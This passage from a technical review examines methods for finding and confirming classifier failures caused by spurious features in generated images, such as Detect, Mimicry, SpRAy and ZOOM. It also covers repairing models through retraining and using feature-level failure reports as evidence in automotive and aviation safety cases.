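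A channel could receive both labels because its effect varies between faces. For example, it may remove thin frames but only alter thick ones, so it has no fixed meaning and a name such as "glasses" fits only some faces. The vision-language model may also have made mistakes. SWAG's recurring channels influenced 2.8 images each on average, so if the model misjudged 10% of edits at random, about 15 of the 60 channels would have at least one wrong label. Errors at that rate would not account for all 35 channels with both labels. People could settle the question by looking at the edits for those channels.

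So few images can't reliably show that a channel is irrelevant. Even if three randomly chosen faces all kept their glasses, the channel might still remove them from as many as 63% of faces, using the usual 95% confidence limit. Detect keeps the original label on every image from a channel it calls spurious, so any face that loses its glasses gets the wrong label. Asking the vision-language model for the correct label of every edited image would catch most of these errors and would add little work.

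### How much depends on the threshold

The 40% threshold applies to the logit, and a 40% fall in the logit may change the probability only slightly. In a two-class model, a logit of 5 corresponds to a probability of 99.3%. If an edit lowers the logit to just under 3, Detect counts the channel as influential, although the probability is still about 95% and the answer has not changed. Many of the "failures" due to spurious features may therefore be correct answers with slightly lower confidence.

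The required drop also varies by image. An image with a logit of 10 needs a drop of more than 4, while one with a logit of 0.5 needs only 0.2. Images the model was already unsure about can therefore contribute many influential channels.

A relative threshold does have an advantage when comparing two-class models, because doubling all of a model's logits changes neither its answers nor which channels pass the 40% threshold. It loses this advantage with more than two classes, because adding 10 to every class's logit leaves all the probabilities the same but raises the required drop by 4 if the target logit was already positive. Such a shift does not affect the margin between the correct class and its closest rival.

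Chen and colleagues list the choice of threshold as one threat to the validity of their results. A tester can address this by reporting the relevance ratio at several thresholds, such as 20%, 40%, 70% and 100%. For a two-class model, a 100% drop takes the logit to zero, so any larger drop changes the answer. If SWAG's ratio were below ResNet50's at every threshold, the ranking of the two models would be much more convincing. The tester should also vary the size of the edit, since moving a channel by 20 instead of 10 would probably push more channels past any given threshold.

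*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a measure called feedback accuracy that needs no such threshold. It uses counterfactuals, which are images altered just enough to change the tested model's answer. Feedback accuracy is the share of counterfactuals that an expert, or a second model standing in for one, judges to really belong to the new class.

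In one of their examples, a smile detector has learned to rely on a watermark. Some counterfactuals give the person a smile, but others only make the watermark bolder, which lowers the feedback accuracy. Like a count of relevant edits, this measure judges each image separately, but it includes only images on which the detector's answer changed. It misses features that weaken an answer without changing it, so a tester might want both measures.

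### Side effects that the labels ignore

Few edits change only one feature. If an edit clearly changes a relevant feature and slightly changes something else, Detect treats the edit as relevant and ignores the smaller change. Chen and colleagues give the example of an edit that removes glasses and also slightly alters the shape of the eyebrows.

They call this rule conservative, and it does keep testers from concluding that a model relies on a spurious feature because of a trivial side effect. But eyebrow height was one of ResNet50's leading spurious features, so in their own example the side effect could be what changes the answer. Suppose the detector gives a face with glasses a logit of 6. Removing the glasses alone would lower it to 2, so the detector would still wrongly report glasses. Changing the eyebrows lowers it by another 3, to −1, and the detector correctly reports no glasses.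 The test passes, and the tester misses both the detector's dependence on eyebrows and its error when only the glasses are removed.

To check for this, the tester can find another channel that changes the eyebrows by the same amount and apply it to faces that keep their glasses. If the logit falls substantially, the original edit should not count as evidence that the detector relies on glasses.

An edit's side effects can also make an irrelevant feature look spurious. For example, a lighting edit might add a reflection that hides part of the frame. The vision-language model is asked only whether glasses appear or disappear, and is told to ignore changes such as lighting and colour tone. The tester would then report a dependence on lighting when the detector may only have trouble with partly hidden frames. Asking the model to list every visible change would help.

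### Comparison with Mimicry

Mimicry, which Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) present in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, looks for images on which a classifier is undecided between two classes. It generates an image of one class, takes the classifier's second most likely class as the target, and generates an example of that. It then mixes the two codes in W, using a separate weight for each layer *n*:

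*w*′ₙ = κₙ*w*₀,ₙ + (1 − κₙ)*w*ₜ,ₙ.

Here *w*₀ is the original code and *w*ₜ is the target code. A search algorithm adjusts the weights κₙ until the two classes are about equally likely. The search needs only the classifier's outputs, but each layer's code affects many features, so the result doesn't show which feature is responsible.

The edited image may also be ambiguous to people. On MNIST, participants in Weißl and colleagues' study recognised the original digit in 46% of cases and the target digit in 42%. If people cannot decide whether a digit is a 5 or a 6, a classifier's uncertainty between the two is not a failure. On ImageNet, participants recognised the original class in only 19% of cases and the target class in 6%.

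Chen and colleagues compared Mimicry, which they all also worked on, with a simplified version of Detect. This version skips the relevance labels, edits every channel that passed the screening, and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. The table gives averages over 50 random starting codes. A similarity of 1 means the edited image is identical to the original, and a smaller boundary distance means the classifier was closer to undecided.

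| Task | Seconds, Detect / Mimicry | Similarity, Detect / Mimicry | Boundary distance, Detect / Mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 1.3 / 96.8 | 0.73 / 0.42 | 0.06 / 3.00 |
| Gender | 3.8 / 96.3 | 0.71 / 0.42 | 0.57 / 1.87 |
| Cars | 3.2 / 51.0 | 0.76 / 0.33 | 0.64 / 0.26 |
| Dog breeds | 3.7 / 12.3 | 0.82 / 0.16 | 0.46 / 0.42 |

Detect was faster and changed the images less in every task, partly because it uses gradients and changes one channel at a time, while Mimicry mixes whole codes without access to the model's weights. But Mimicry came significantly closer to the decision boundary on cars, though there was no significant difference on dog breeds. Chen and colleagues think the car detector is robust enough that only large-scale changes affect it much. One channel may not be able to produce such a change, so a tester might have to edit several together.

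The relevance labels helped on glasses, where full Detect reduced the boundary distance to 0.035. On gender, they raised it to 2.44, which was worse than Mimicry. Hair, makeup, facial hair and face shape all affect which gender people perceive, and often no single feature decides it. Relevant and irrelevant channels are much easier to tell apart when the correct answer depends on one visible object, such as glasses.

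### Comparison with SpRAy heatmaps

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) is a way to search for spurious features without generating images, introduced in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). It starts with a heatmap for each image, showing how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's answer. It then shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and groups similar ones by spectral clustering. A person looks at each group to see what the classifier was using.

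On photographs of horses, this produced four groups. In one, an older type of classifier had used the horse and rider. In another, it had used hurdles and other equestrian surroundings. In the remaining two, it had used a source tag printed on the photograph, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the cause by pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, which changed the classifier's answer from car to horse.

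SpRAy was less informative about glasses. When Chen and colleagues applied it to glasses detection, it suggested nine groups, but a plot of the heatmaps showed a mostly continuous cloud. The heatmaps repeatedly highlighted the area around the glasses. A detector could produce such heatmaps by relying on either the presence of glasses or the style of the frames. A source tag is easier to find because it is in the corner of the photograph, away from the horse.

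The comparison is probably a little unfair to SpRAy. Delzer and Bender note that heatmaps from a network's deeper layers can separate features that overlap in the image, while Chen and colleagues appear to have used pixel heatmaps. Chen and colleagues also wrote their own version of SpRAy because they had no official code, although *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (2021) had released open-source tools for this kind of analysis. Even so, Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy worked poorly on complex features. For instance, it did not separate images by gender well when a hair colour classifier had learned to use gender as a cue.

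Neither detector had a known spurious feature, so the comparison cannot show how many spurious features each method misses. A fairer test would add one to the training photographs, such as a watermark that usually appears with glasses, and check which method reports it. The generator would have to learn from the same watermarked photographs.

### When relevance takes expertise

Detect's labels depend on a vision-language model recognising the features that determine the correct answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a general-purpose model may be unable to do this for dog breeds or medical images. They recommend the simplified version of Detect in such cases, but that version cannot distinguish a justified change of answer from a failure.

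A dataset used by Delzer and Bender shows how a label could be wrong. It contains microscope images of ovarian follicles, which a classifier must sort into primordial and growing. The correct criterion is the number of cell layers around the follicle, but 80% of the growing follicles are large, compared with 17% of the primordial ones. A vision-language model without the relevant training might well treat size as a reason to change the answer. Detect would then label a size channel relevant, and relying on size would make the classifier look better.

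For cars, Chen and colleagues assume that every influential channel is irrelevant to the correct answer, because the generator produces only cars. That is reasonable for a bronze tint but doubtful for changes of shape. YOLOv8's accuracy on car photographs was 78.8% when only "car" counted as correct and 97.6% when "truck" counted too, because some of the vehicles could be either. An edit that makes a car taller and boxier may produce something a person would also call a truck. Someone should check the shape edits before reporting them as failures, but the colour edits probably don't need this check.

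## Confirming the cause and repairing the model

A report that a classifier fails on people with thick-framed glasses is a hypothesis until someone tests it on images that weren't used to produce it. If the failure is confirmed, engineers change the training data or the model and test again. Both tests need evidence that doesn't come from the generator, because a flaw in the generator can cause failures that never happen with real photographs. Retraining on generated images can then remove those failures without improving the model's answers on real photographs.

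### Planting a known fault

Engineers seldom know the true cause of a failure, so they can't easily tell whether a method has found it. They can get round this by planting a fault, which means training a model to depend on a chosen feature and checking whether the method reports that feature. Luo and colleagues did this for ZOOM, their search for edits that change a classifier's answer. They trained a classifier of perceived age on 20,200 CelebA photographs, chosen so that bangs almost always went with youth:

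| | Bangs | No bangs |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 10,000 | 100 |
| Not young | 100 | 10,000 |

A classifier that used only bangs would get 99% of these photographs right (20,000/20,200). Bangs had the highest bar in ZOOM's histogram. The researchers planted other features in the same way, including lipstick, and the planted feature had the highest bar each time.

Bangs also ranked first when AttGAN made the edits. Those edits do not depend on CLIP, so an error in how CLIP represents bangs cannot explain both results. AttGAN was trained on labels for both bangs and youth, so its training favoured edits that change one without the other. The check is narrower than ZOOM, however, because AttGAN covers only 15 attributes. Adding another would mean labelling photographs and retraining AttGAN, whereas ZOOM needs only a new phrase.

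The task was easy for both methods because the link between bangs and youth was nearly perfect and bangs were already on the list of features to test. Most shortcuts that a classifier learns by accident are probably weaker. A harder test would plant the same fault at several strengths. With 2,500 photographs in each of the two small groups instead of 100, bangs would predict youth only 80% of the time, and the score for bangs should fall. It should be lower still for a classifier trained on groups of equal size. Leaving bangs off the list in one trial would show which other feature ZOOM selects when the real cause is missing.

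Training on skewed data also does not guarantee that the classifier learned the intended shortcut, but testing it on real photographs can show whether it did. If the classifier relies on bangs, its accuracy should be poor on older people with bangs and young people without them.

### Scoring attributions against measured failure rates

A planted fault shows which feature should come first, but not how large its effect should be. Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, put a number on the effect. They study robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which convert camera images and a written instruction into movements. Six corruptions can make the robot's task harder: altered lighting, a different table, a moved camera, an extra object, blur and fog. If *c* is the set of corruptions present and *r*(*c*) is the probability that the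 robot fails, the attribution for corruption *k* is

Δₖ = *r*(*c*) − *r*(*c* without *k*).

The method uses one image and the instruction to estimate how likely failure would be without fog. It encodes the scene and the corruptions separately, with a block of numbers for each corruption. It then sets the fog block to zero and recalculates the probability of failure.

The ground truth comes from simulated robot runs, so no one has to judge what caused a failure. For each of two control models, OpenVLA and π0.5, the researchers simulated 200 episodes without corruptions and 100 under each of 23 corruptions or combinations of them. The correct attribution is the failure rate with the corruption minus the rate without it, or zero if the difference is negative. These rates are averages over ten tasks and many starting positions, so they cannot be used to check an attribution for a particular scene.

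Sobolewski and colleagues also asked three vision-language models to rate each corruption's responsibility from 0 to 10 and divided the ratings by 10. The table shows the average error, where 0.1 is an error of ten percentage points in the failure rate. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest error of the three in every column.

| | OpenVLA, one corruption | OpenVLA, several | π0.5, one corruption | π0.5, several |
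|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scene and corruption codes | 0.095 | 0.101 | 0.019 | 0.064 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.207 | 0.237 | 0.332 | 0.252 |

The comparison puts the vision-language models at a disadvantage, because a responsibility rating is not an estimate of a change in failure rate. A fairer measure is regret, the benefit lost by correcting the corruption that a method ranks first instead of the one whose removal helps most. The new method also did better on this measure for OpenVLA, with a regret of 0.011 against 0.098 for the best vision-language model. More than 90% of the time, the stronger of these models correctly identified which corruptions were present. Recognising a change in an image is evidently much easier than judging its effect on the tested model, so a test generator can reasonably use a vision-language model to name an edit but should measure the edit's effect directly.

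The ground truth is also imprecise, because only a fifth of the episodes, about 20 per combination, were used for testing. OpenVLA's 43% failure rate in fog, for example, would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points if measured on 20 episodes. An average error of 0.1 may therefore be close to the smallest this test could detect. On a real robot, all four predictions were within 0.03 of the measured attributions, but those measurements included the episodes used to train the method.

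One result for OpenVLA, a robot-control model, is directly relevant to image classifiers. When both the lighting and the camera position were changed, the method predicted that correcting the lighting alone would lower the failure rate by 0.04, correcting the camera alone by 0.19, and correcting both by 0.86, close to the measured 0.85. Either change was enough to make the robot fail, so correcting only one helped little.

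A tester should therefore make the edit in both directions. Thickening the strokes of correctly classified digits shows whether thickness can cause failures, and thinning the strokes of misclassified thick digits shows whether a repair aimed at thickness would help. If many digits fail in the first test but few recover in the second, the failing digits probably have another problem too, such as a slant. These tests are easier to run on a classifier, which can process both versions of a digit in a fraction of a second, than on a robot, which can't easily repeat an episode with only the fog removed.

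### Asking people what the edits changed

Edits do not always make the intended change, so in their study of matched faces, Balakrishnan and colleagues had people label the random faces used to calculate the editing directions and rate the edited faces. They chose human labels because a trained classifier's biases would have carried over into the directions. They measured the gender classifiers' errors using the human ratings, which included scales of six skin tones and five hair lengths.

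*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, 2023) applied the idea to systems that decide whether two images show the same person. The researchers started with 100 generated faces and made six versions of each, one for every combination of gender (male or female) and race (white, Black or East Asian). They varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of every version, which gave 10,200 images. Because generated faces don't belong to real people, there was no record of which pairs matched. Nine people therefore judged each of 48,000 pairs on a scale from "likely same" to "likely different", and the researchers used the consensus as the correct answer.

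These judgements are needed because ageing a face can change it so much that people see someone else, and a recognition system that then classifies it as a different person has not failed. All three systems that Liang and colleagues tested made the fewest errors on white faces. The annotators' judgements showed no significant difference between demographic groups, so this gap is unlikely to exist just because the edits changed the identity of Black and East Asian faces more. The annotators could still share a bias, since people tend to find faces of other races harder to tell apart.

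Unlike the earlier study, this one used a classifier's labels to find the directions for race and gender. The method seems to have worked, since people's ratings of gender, age and expression followed the intended changes. The researchers considered the changes to pose and lighting precise enough to trust without ratings.

The study needed 555,000 annotations, far more than a tester needs to confirm one feature. Nine people judging 200 edited pairs would give 1,800 judgements, enough to show how often the edit works and whether it changes the correct answer.

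### Separating the feature from the generator's flaws

People can approve an image that still contains something that affects a classifier. In *Ensembling with Deep Generative Views*, Chai, Zhu and colleagues found StyleGAN2 codes for real photographs of faces, cats and cars and regenerated the photographs from them. Classifiers tended to be less accurate on the regenerated images, even though these had not been edited. Some of the loss probably comes from the generator's failure to reproduce fine textures, ornate backgrounds or unusual poses. Generated images also contain artefacts left by the generator, which are regular enough for other programs to identify the images as fake.

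Regenerating a photograph can also hide a real failure. Chai and colleagues altered photographs with tiny perturbations designed to fool a smile classifier, then regenerated them. This restored much of the classifier's lost accuracy because the generator did not fully reproduce the perturbations. If a classifier is wrong on a photograph but right on the regenerated version, the tester will have to study that failure some other way.

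Visible flaws are easier to deal with. Some of the faces Liang and colleagues generated had malformed fingers beside them, so the researchers painted everything outside the head white before showing the images to people or to the recognition systems.

For flaws that nobody can see, a tester could use control edits, though this is not an established practice. The tester picks style channels at random from the same layer as the named channel and scales each edit to change the pixels by the same average amount. Suppose that thickening the frames makes a glasses detector fail on 60 of 1,000 faces, while edits to 20 random channels each cause between 5 and 50 failures, averaging 30. About half of the 60 failures could then come from disturbing the image at all. If the frame channel were no different from the others, it would still cause the most failures of the 21 channels about 5% of the time.

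That calculation requires new faces, because the search chose the frame channel for its large effect on the original faces. Random channels also cannot reveal a flaw specific to the frame channel, such as a faint halo that appears only when the frames thicken.

Ordinary image processing can change some features without the generator. For example, the Morpho-MNIST software can thicken the strokes of real digits. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers changed the skin colour in real photographs to test gender classifiers, but doing the same for an attribute such as hair length would be too laborious.

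For features like that, the tester can compare real photographs that differ in the named feature but match on others that might matter, such as pose, lighting and age. Suppose the tester finds 200 pairs of people wearing glasses, with one person in each pair wearing thick frames and the other thin. In 170 pairs the detector is right about both people or wrong about both. In 24 pairs it fails only on the person with thick frames, and in 6 only on the person with thin ones. The estimated effect is (24 − 6)/200, or 9 percentage points. If frame thickness made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 700 tries. The people in each pair still differ in ways the tester did not match, so this evidence has a different weakness from the evidence produced with the generator. If both kinds of evidence suggest that thick frames cause failures, the case is much stronger than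 with either alone.

CLIP can help find the photographs. Johnson and colleagues used it to rank images by how well they matched each participant's description of a failing group, then went through the best matches by hand and kept up to 40. They found at least 15, their minimum, for 136 of the 180 descriptions. Fifteen photographs give only a rough estimate of accuracy. If a model's true accuracy on a group is 70%, the estimate has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, compared with 5 for 100 photographs. Their check also compared each group with typical images of the same object without matching other features, so it could confirm that a model does worse on broccoli on pizza, but not that the pizza is the reason.

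### Retraining on the failing images

Once the cause is reasonably certain, the most direct repair is to add images with the troublesome feature to the training data. Chen and colleagues repaired their ResNet50 glasses detector with images from Detect, labelled by a vision-language model. They trained on a mixture of 80% CelebA photographs and 20% generated images, updating only the network's last layer, with a small learning rate and at most 20 passes through the data.

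Luo and colleagues retrained ordinary age and big-lips classifiers on CelebA photographs mixed with images from ZOOM. At each step, they used ZOOM to search for edits that changed the current classifier's predictions, then trained the classifier to make the same prediction for the edited image as for the original. They measured flip resistance, the percentage of edited images for which the classifier's prediction stays the same, after 25 and 100 search iterations.

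| Classifier and measure on generated images | Generated images, before → after | CelebA accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses, accuracy | 93.5% → 100% | 99.7% → 99.7% |
| Perceived age, flip resistance at 25 iterations | 19.54% → 97.36% | 86.10% → 86.29% |
| Perceived age, flip resistance at 100 iterations | 9.04% → 95.65% | as above |
| Big lips, flip resistance at 25 iterations | 14.12% → 99.19% | 74.36% → 75.39% |
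| Big lips, flip resistance at 100 iterations | 5.93% → 88.91% | as above |

All the large improvements are on images from the generator that supplied the training images. On real photographs, the glasses detector's accuracy did not change and the age classifier's rose by 0.19 percentage points. CelebA's test set has about 20,000 photographs, so this is a net gain of fewer than 40 correct answers, which could easily be due to chance. The gain of about one percentage point for big lips is more convincing, although retraining with another random seed might also shift accuracy by some fraction of that.

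Results on generated images could improve for several reasons even if the model has not really been repaired. One is that the classifier may learn to recognise the generator's artefacts and treat images containing them differently. For example, if most of the generated training images showed people with glasses, a glasses detector could do well on generated images by predicting "glasses" whenever it detected the artefacts. Balancing the labels of the generated images removes this particular shortcut.

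Another possibility is that the test set contains near-copies of training images. Chen and colleagues set aside a random 20% of the generated images for testing, and Detect makes many edits to each starting face, so the same face with slightly different glasses could be in both sets. Putting all the edits of a face in the same set would prevent this.

Another drawback of flip resistance is that a classifier would score 100% if it gave everybody the same label, such as "young". The CelebA accuracy shows that the repaired classifiers did not do this, but Luo and colleagues' training uses the classifier's own output as the label, even when it is wrong. If the classifier labels a young woman as older, training on the edited versions of her image reinforces the mistake. Training on true labels would avoid this problem.

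A repair can work and still barely change overall accuracy on CelebA. If older people with bangs make up 1% of the photographs, and a repair raises accuracy on them from 60% to 90%, overall accuracy rises by only 0.3 percentage points. The retest should therefore concentrate on real photographs with the feature linked to the failures, and report accuracy on them separately. Luo and colleagues could have done this with their planted fault, because CelebA has real photographs of older people with bangs and young people without them. Repairing the biased classifier and testing it on those two groups would have shown whether it still relied on bangs, but they published repairs only for the ordinary classifiers.

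Training on generated images can improve accuracy on real ones. Chai and colleagues' 12-breed cat classifier improved from 92.3% to 93.2% on real photographs after they trained it on StyleGAN2-altered versions of its training photographs, each with the original's true label. The gain is modest, and they found that other ways of varying the training images could do slightly better than using StyleGAN2's versions when classifying.

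A repair can also target a feature directly. *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, 2024) describes DeepAtash, a tool that generates failing inputs whose features fall in a range the engineer chooses, such as one that is common in use but rare in the training data. Fine-tuning on these inputs improved the tested models on the chosen features without making them worse elsewhere.

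A team can test what the generated failures contribute by retraining a copy of the model for equally long on the original photographs plus unedited generated images. Any improvement that this copy shares with the repaired model comes from extra training or from exposure to the generator's images, not from the diagnosis. The team should then rerun the search on the repaired model. Chen and colleagues report only accuracy after the repair, so it is unclear whether their glasses detector still responds to eyebrow height. A repaired model may also stop relying on one shortcut, such as bangs, and rely more on another, such as hair colour.

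### Whether feature descriptions help people

Engineers choose a repair based on what they conclude from the report. Zohdinasab compared named features with heatmaps by asking software engineering researchers to explain ten misclassified 5s from MNIST and ten positive film reviews that a model had labelled negative. For each error, participants saw three explanations. One listed the input's feature values, such as the brightness and orientation of the digit or the number of negative words in the review. The other two were heatmaps from integrated gradients, which marks individual pixels or words, and from LIME, which marks larger regions of an image. Participants ticked every explanation that seemed a possible reason for the error, or none.

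| Explanation chosen | Digits (29 people, 290 answers) | Film reviews (19 people, 190 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature values | 24% | 39% |
| Integrated gradients | 30% | 66% |
| LIME | 22% | 32% |
| None | 37% | 13% |

Named features did no better than heatmaps, and for digits the most common answer was that none of the explanations made sense. Different explanations suited different errors. Participants chose both the feature values and integrated gradients in only 24 of the 290 answers about digits. For one image of a 5, 23 of the 29 participants chose integrated gradients, which had marked the pixels that closed the top of the digit into a loop, like a 9. A report can only explain errors using the features on its list, and this list covered brightness, orientation and breaks in the stroke, no combination of which describes a loop.

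The participants judged whether an explanation was plausible, and nobody checked whether it was true. The survey may also undervalue named features, because participants saw only the feature values of single inputs. An engineer can see from DeepHyperion's maps that a feature matters across many inputs. Zohdinasab and colleagues outline the cells of those maps where the estimated chance of failure is above 80% and the lower end of its confidence interval is above 65%.

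A map with clear failure regions can still be of little use for repair. DeepHyperion also tested a driving model in a simulator. Both maps with clear failure regions used the car's average lane position, while a map of the number of turns against the sharpest bend had no such regions. Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that features of the model's behaviour may describe failures better than features of the road. However, lane position results from how the model drives, so an engineer who knows that the model fails when it drives near the edge of the lane still does not know which roads to add to the training data.

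Some methods find features automatically, and people then have to interpret the resulting groups of images. Zohdinasab's DeepTheia makes its maps from the main directions of variation inside a neural network, so the axes have no names. In a test that collected 80 responses, crowdworkers compared four images from one map cell with four from widely separated cells. For both digits and ImageNet photographs, they judged the images from the same cell to be more similar in 78% of responses. Zohdinasab suggests that this similarity may point to an understandable reason for the failures.

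Johnson and colleagues' study is a reason to doubt that. Their participants found errors grouped by algorithms easier to describe than random ones, and their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 images instead of 9. But descriptions that fitted more images were no more likely to be correct.

People's opinions of an explanation are similarly weak evidence. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020), crowdworkers gave 5,971 answers about 1,200 displays of features linked to a classifier's errors. Each display had example images, heatmaps, and images altered to strengthen the feature. In 93% of the answers, the crowdworkers rated the heatmaps, the altered images, or both as useful, and heatmaps were the favourite. Johnson and colleagues object that such studies test whether people can describe a group of images, but not whether the model does worse on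 that group.

A more demanding test is whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do next. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared groups of participants in an online study, using the same heatmap technique as SpRAy. The heatmaps helped people notice some of the features the network was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its answers on new images. An engineer who can't predict those answers will struggle to choose the right training data.

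Several of Johnson and colleagues' participants asked to see more images than the 20 provided, and one wanted to retrieve others to check a description. The researchers recommend tools that let people test a description immediately and look for both supporting cases and counterexamples. A generator with named directions could do this quickly. An engineer who suspects that thick glasses frames cause failures could add them to 50 new faces and count how many the model still gets right, then repeat the check on real photographs before collecting any data.

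None of these studies tested whether named features lead to better repairs. To find out, researchers could give two groups of engineers a classifier with the same planted fault. One group would get a feature-level report and the other only the failing images, and each group would then choose 1,000 new training photographs. Comparing the retrained classifiers' accuracy on real counterexamples would show which group had understood the fault better.

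## Using feature-level failure reports in a risk argument

A manufacturer that knows its stop-sign detector does badly in low light still has to decide whether the car is safe enough to sell. It sets out its reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. An assessor then checks whether the evidence supports each claim.

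A feature-level failure report could support four different claims in a safety case:

- Low light can lead to a hazard.
- The detector's failure rate in low light is 8%.
- A repair has lowered that rate.
- The search has found every important cause of failure.

A few confirmed failures can be enough to show that low light is dangerous. The other claims need more evidence, and a generator cannot supply all of it.

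### Low light as a triggering condition

A car can behave dangerously even when nothing in it is broken, for instance because its camera system cannot recognise a sign in fog. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers such cases. It calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency and the circumstance that activates it a triggering condition. In one of its examples, an automatic emergency braking system brakes on a highway because it mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake.

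A feature report can identify that circumstance. Under ISO 21448, a feature is a "potential" triggering condition if testers have not yet shown that it can set off a dangerous reaction. A feature linked to failures only in generated images belongs in this category.

ISO 21448 defines hazards by the behaviour of the whole vehicle, so a detector failure is not by itself a hazard, even on real photographs. A detector that misses a stop sign in one video frame may find it in the next. But misses tend to occur together, because low light affects every frame as the car approaches the sign. A detector with a 5% miss rate is therefore more likely to miss the same sign ten times in a row than if its misses were independent, in which case this would almost never happen.

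This also makes an average over all frames misleading. In the safety argument for a stop-sign detector in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), one requirement is that the detector locate the sign correctly in 95% of frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. Suppose 5% of those frames are dark, and the detector misses the sign in all of them but makes no other errors. It would meet the requirement even though the car would drive past every stop sign in the dark.

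Hawkins's example closes this gap by also requiring the detector to reach its target score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. A feature report shows which of these ranges cause failures and may suggest others to add. This is the claim such reports support best, because it needs only a few real failures, traced through to the car's behaviour, and does not depend on how common low light is.

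### Named features and generated images in the standards

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 21448 to AI. It gives principles from which each project builds its own safety argument. It does not set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable level of risk, on the grounds that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly.

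Feature reports are particularly well suited to one of the requirements that Hawkins lists from ISO/PAS 8800. If an AI system meets its safety requirements for only part of the range of inputs it should handle, its developers must identify this and report it to the engineers responsible for the larger system. For example, they might report that the detector misses too many signs below a certain light level.

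Hawkins's example also uses generated images. The dataset has too few photographs with heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic images. They use generative AI for rain and glare, and simple mathematical models for fog. They check a random sample of the AI-generated images for relevance and accuracy. People who did not develop the detector assemble the final verification set. It includes existing images altered to represent conditions that could not be photographed, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

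This example illustrates how to apply the specification and is not the safety case of a car on the road, but it suggests that an assessor working to ISO/PAS 8800 could accept generated images as part of the evidence. Ansys, a simulation software company, also lists synthetic test cases among the testing methods that ISO/PAS 8800 suggests. Neither source presents synthetic data as a replacement for real images.

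Two other documents are based on a structured safety argument. AMLAS, guidance from the University of York, provides argument templates for each stage of developing a machine learning component. Under UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, developers largely choose their own tests and pass marks, but they are expected to keep checking the argument's assumptions once the product is in use, such as how often the car drives in low light.

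European aviation rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI requirements, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), public comments closed in March 2026 and EASA had not responded to them as of September. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. So no final rule yet settles whether generated images count as evidence.

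*Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) explains that EASA's guidance requires developers to define the operating conditions for a machine learning component and use that definition to manage their data. The conditions could include named features such as light level, each with a range that the component must handle. EASA does not prescribe a format or method for writing the definition, so developers could use a feature report to help write it.

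ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, may also change. A working draft of the second edition entered the study stage in July 2026.

### From a failure rate in low light to an overall rate

Suppose the stop-sign detector misses 8% of signs in low light and 0.5% of all others. The overall failure rate is the average of the failure rates in each condition, weighted by how common that condition is. The table compares the overall rate in actual use, if 5% of signs are in low light, with the rate on the generator's images, if 20% are.

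| Condition | Failure rate | Share in use | Contribution | Share in generator | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low light | 8% | 5% | 0.400% | 20% | 1.6% |
| All else | 0.5% | 95% | 0.475% | 80% | 0.4% |
| Total | | 100% | 0.875% | 100% | 2.0% |

The detector and its failure rate in each condition are the same in both cases. Only the mix of conditions differs. The mix in actual use is the operational distribution, and it has to come from a source other than the generator, such as records of where and when the cars drive.

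The difference can determine whether the car meets its safety requirement. Hawkins's example limits the number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. If a car passes 200 stop signs in that distance, it misses 1.75 of them on average at the operational rate and 4 at the generator's rate. With a limit of 2, the car would meet the requirement only at the operational rate.

How often each condition occurs in operation also varies by region and season. In a northern winter, low light might account for 10% of signs instead of 5%, which would raise the overall failure rate to 1.25% and the number of missed signs to 2.5. A safety case should therefore state the region and season that its figures cover.

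Correcting the shares is not enough if the generated images within a condition also differ from real driving. Suppose the detector misses 2% of signs at dusk and 14% at night, and the generator's low-light images are split evenly between the two, giving an average of 8%. If 90% of low-light driving takes place at dusk, the correct rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 14%, or 3.2%, and the overall rate falls from 0.875% to 0.635%. This error can be corrected by dividing low light into narrower ranges, or by measuring the rate on real low-light photographs from the roads where the car will drive.

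The failure rate can depend heavily on how testers choose latent codes. In *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025) tested a traffic-sign classifier on images from a VAE with 16 latent dimensions, whose decoder also took the sign class as input. The classifier failed on 7.8% of the images when they sampled each dimension at random between −1 and 1, and on 75.9% when they searched near such codes for difficult images.

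The failure rate also depended on the range of the random codes. It was 2% when each dimension was between −0.5 and 0.5, 18% between −1.5 and 1.5, and 33% between −2 and 2. Some images from the wider ranges may be unrealistic. The classifier's error rate on the dataset's real test photographs was 10.9%. A tester could choose a range that gives the same rate on generated images, but the failures might still be of quite different kinds.

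These percentages from the VAE do not estimate how often the classifier would fail on the road. They are more useful for comparing models. A second, more accurate classifier failed less often on both the random images (1.7%) and the searched ones (44.2%).

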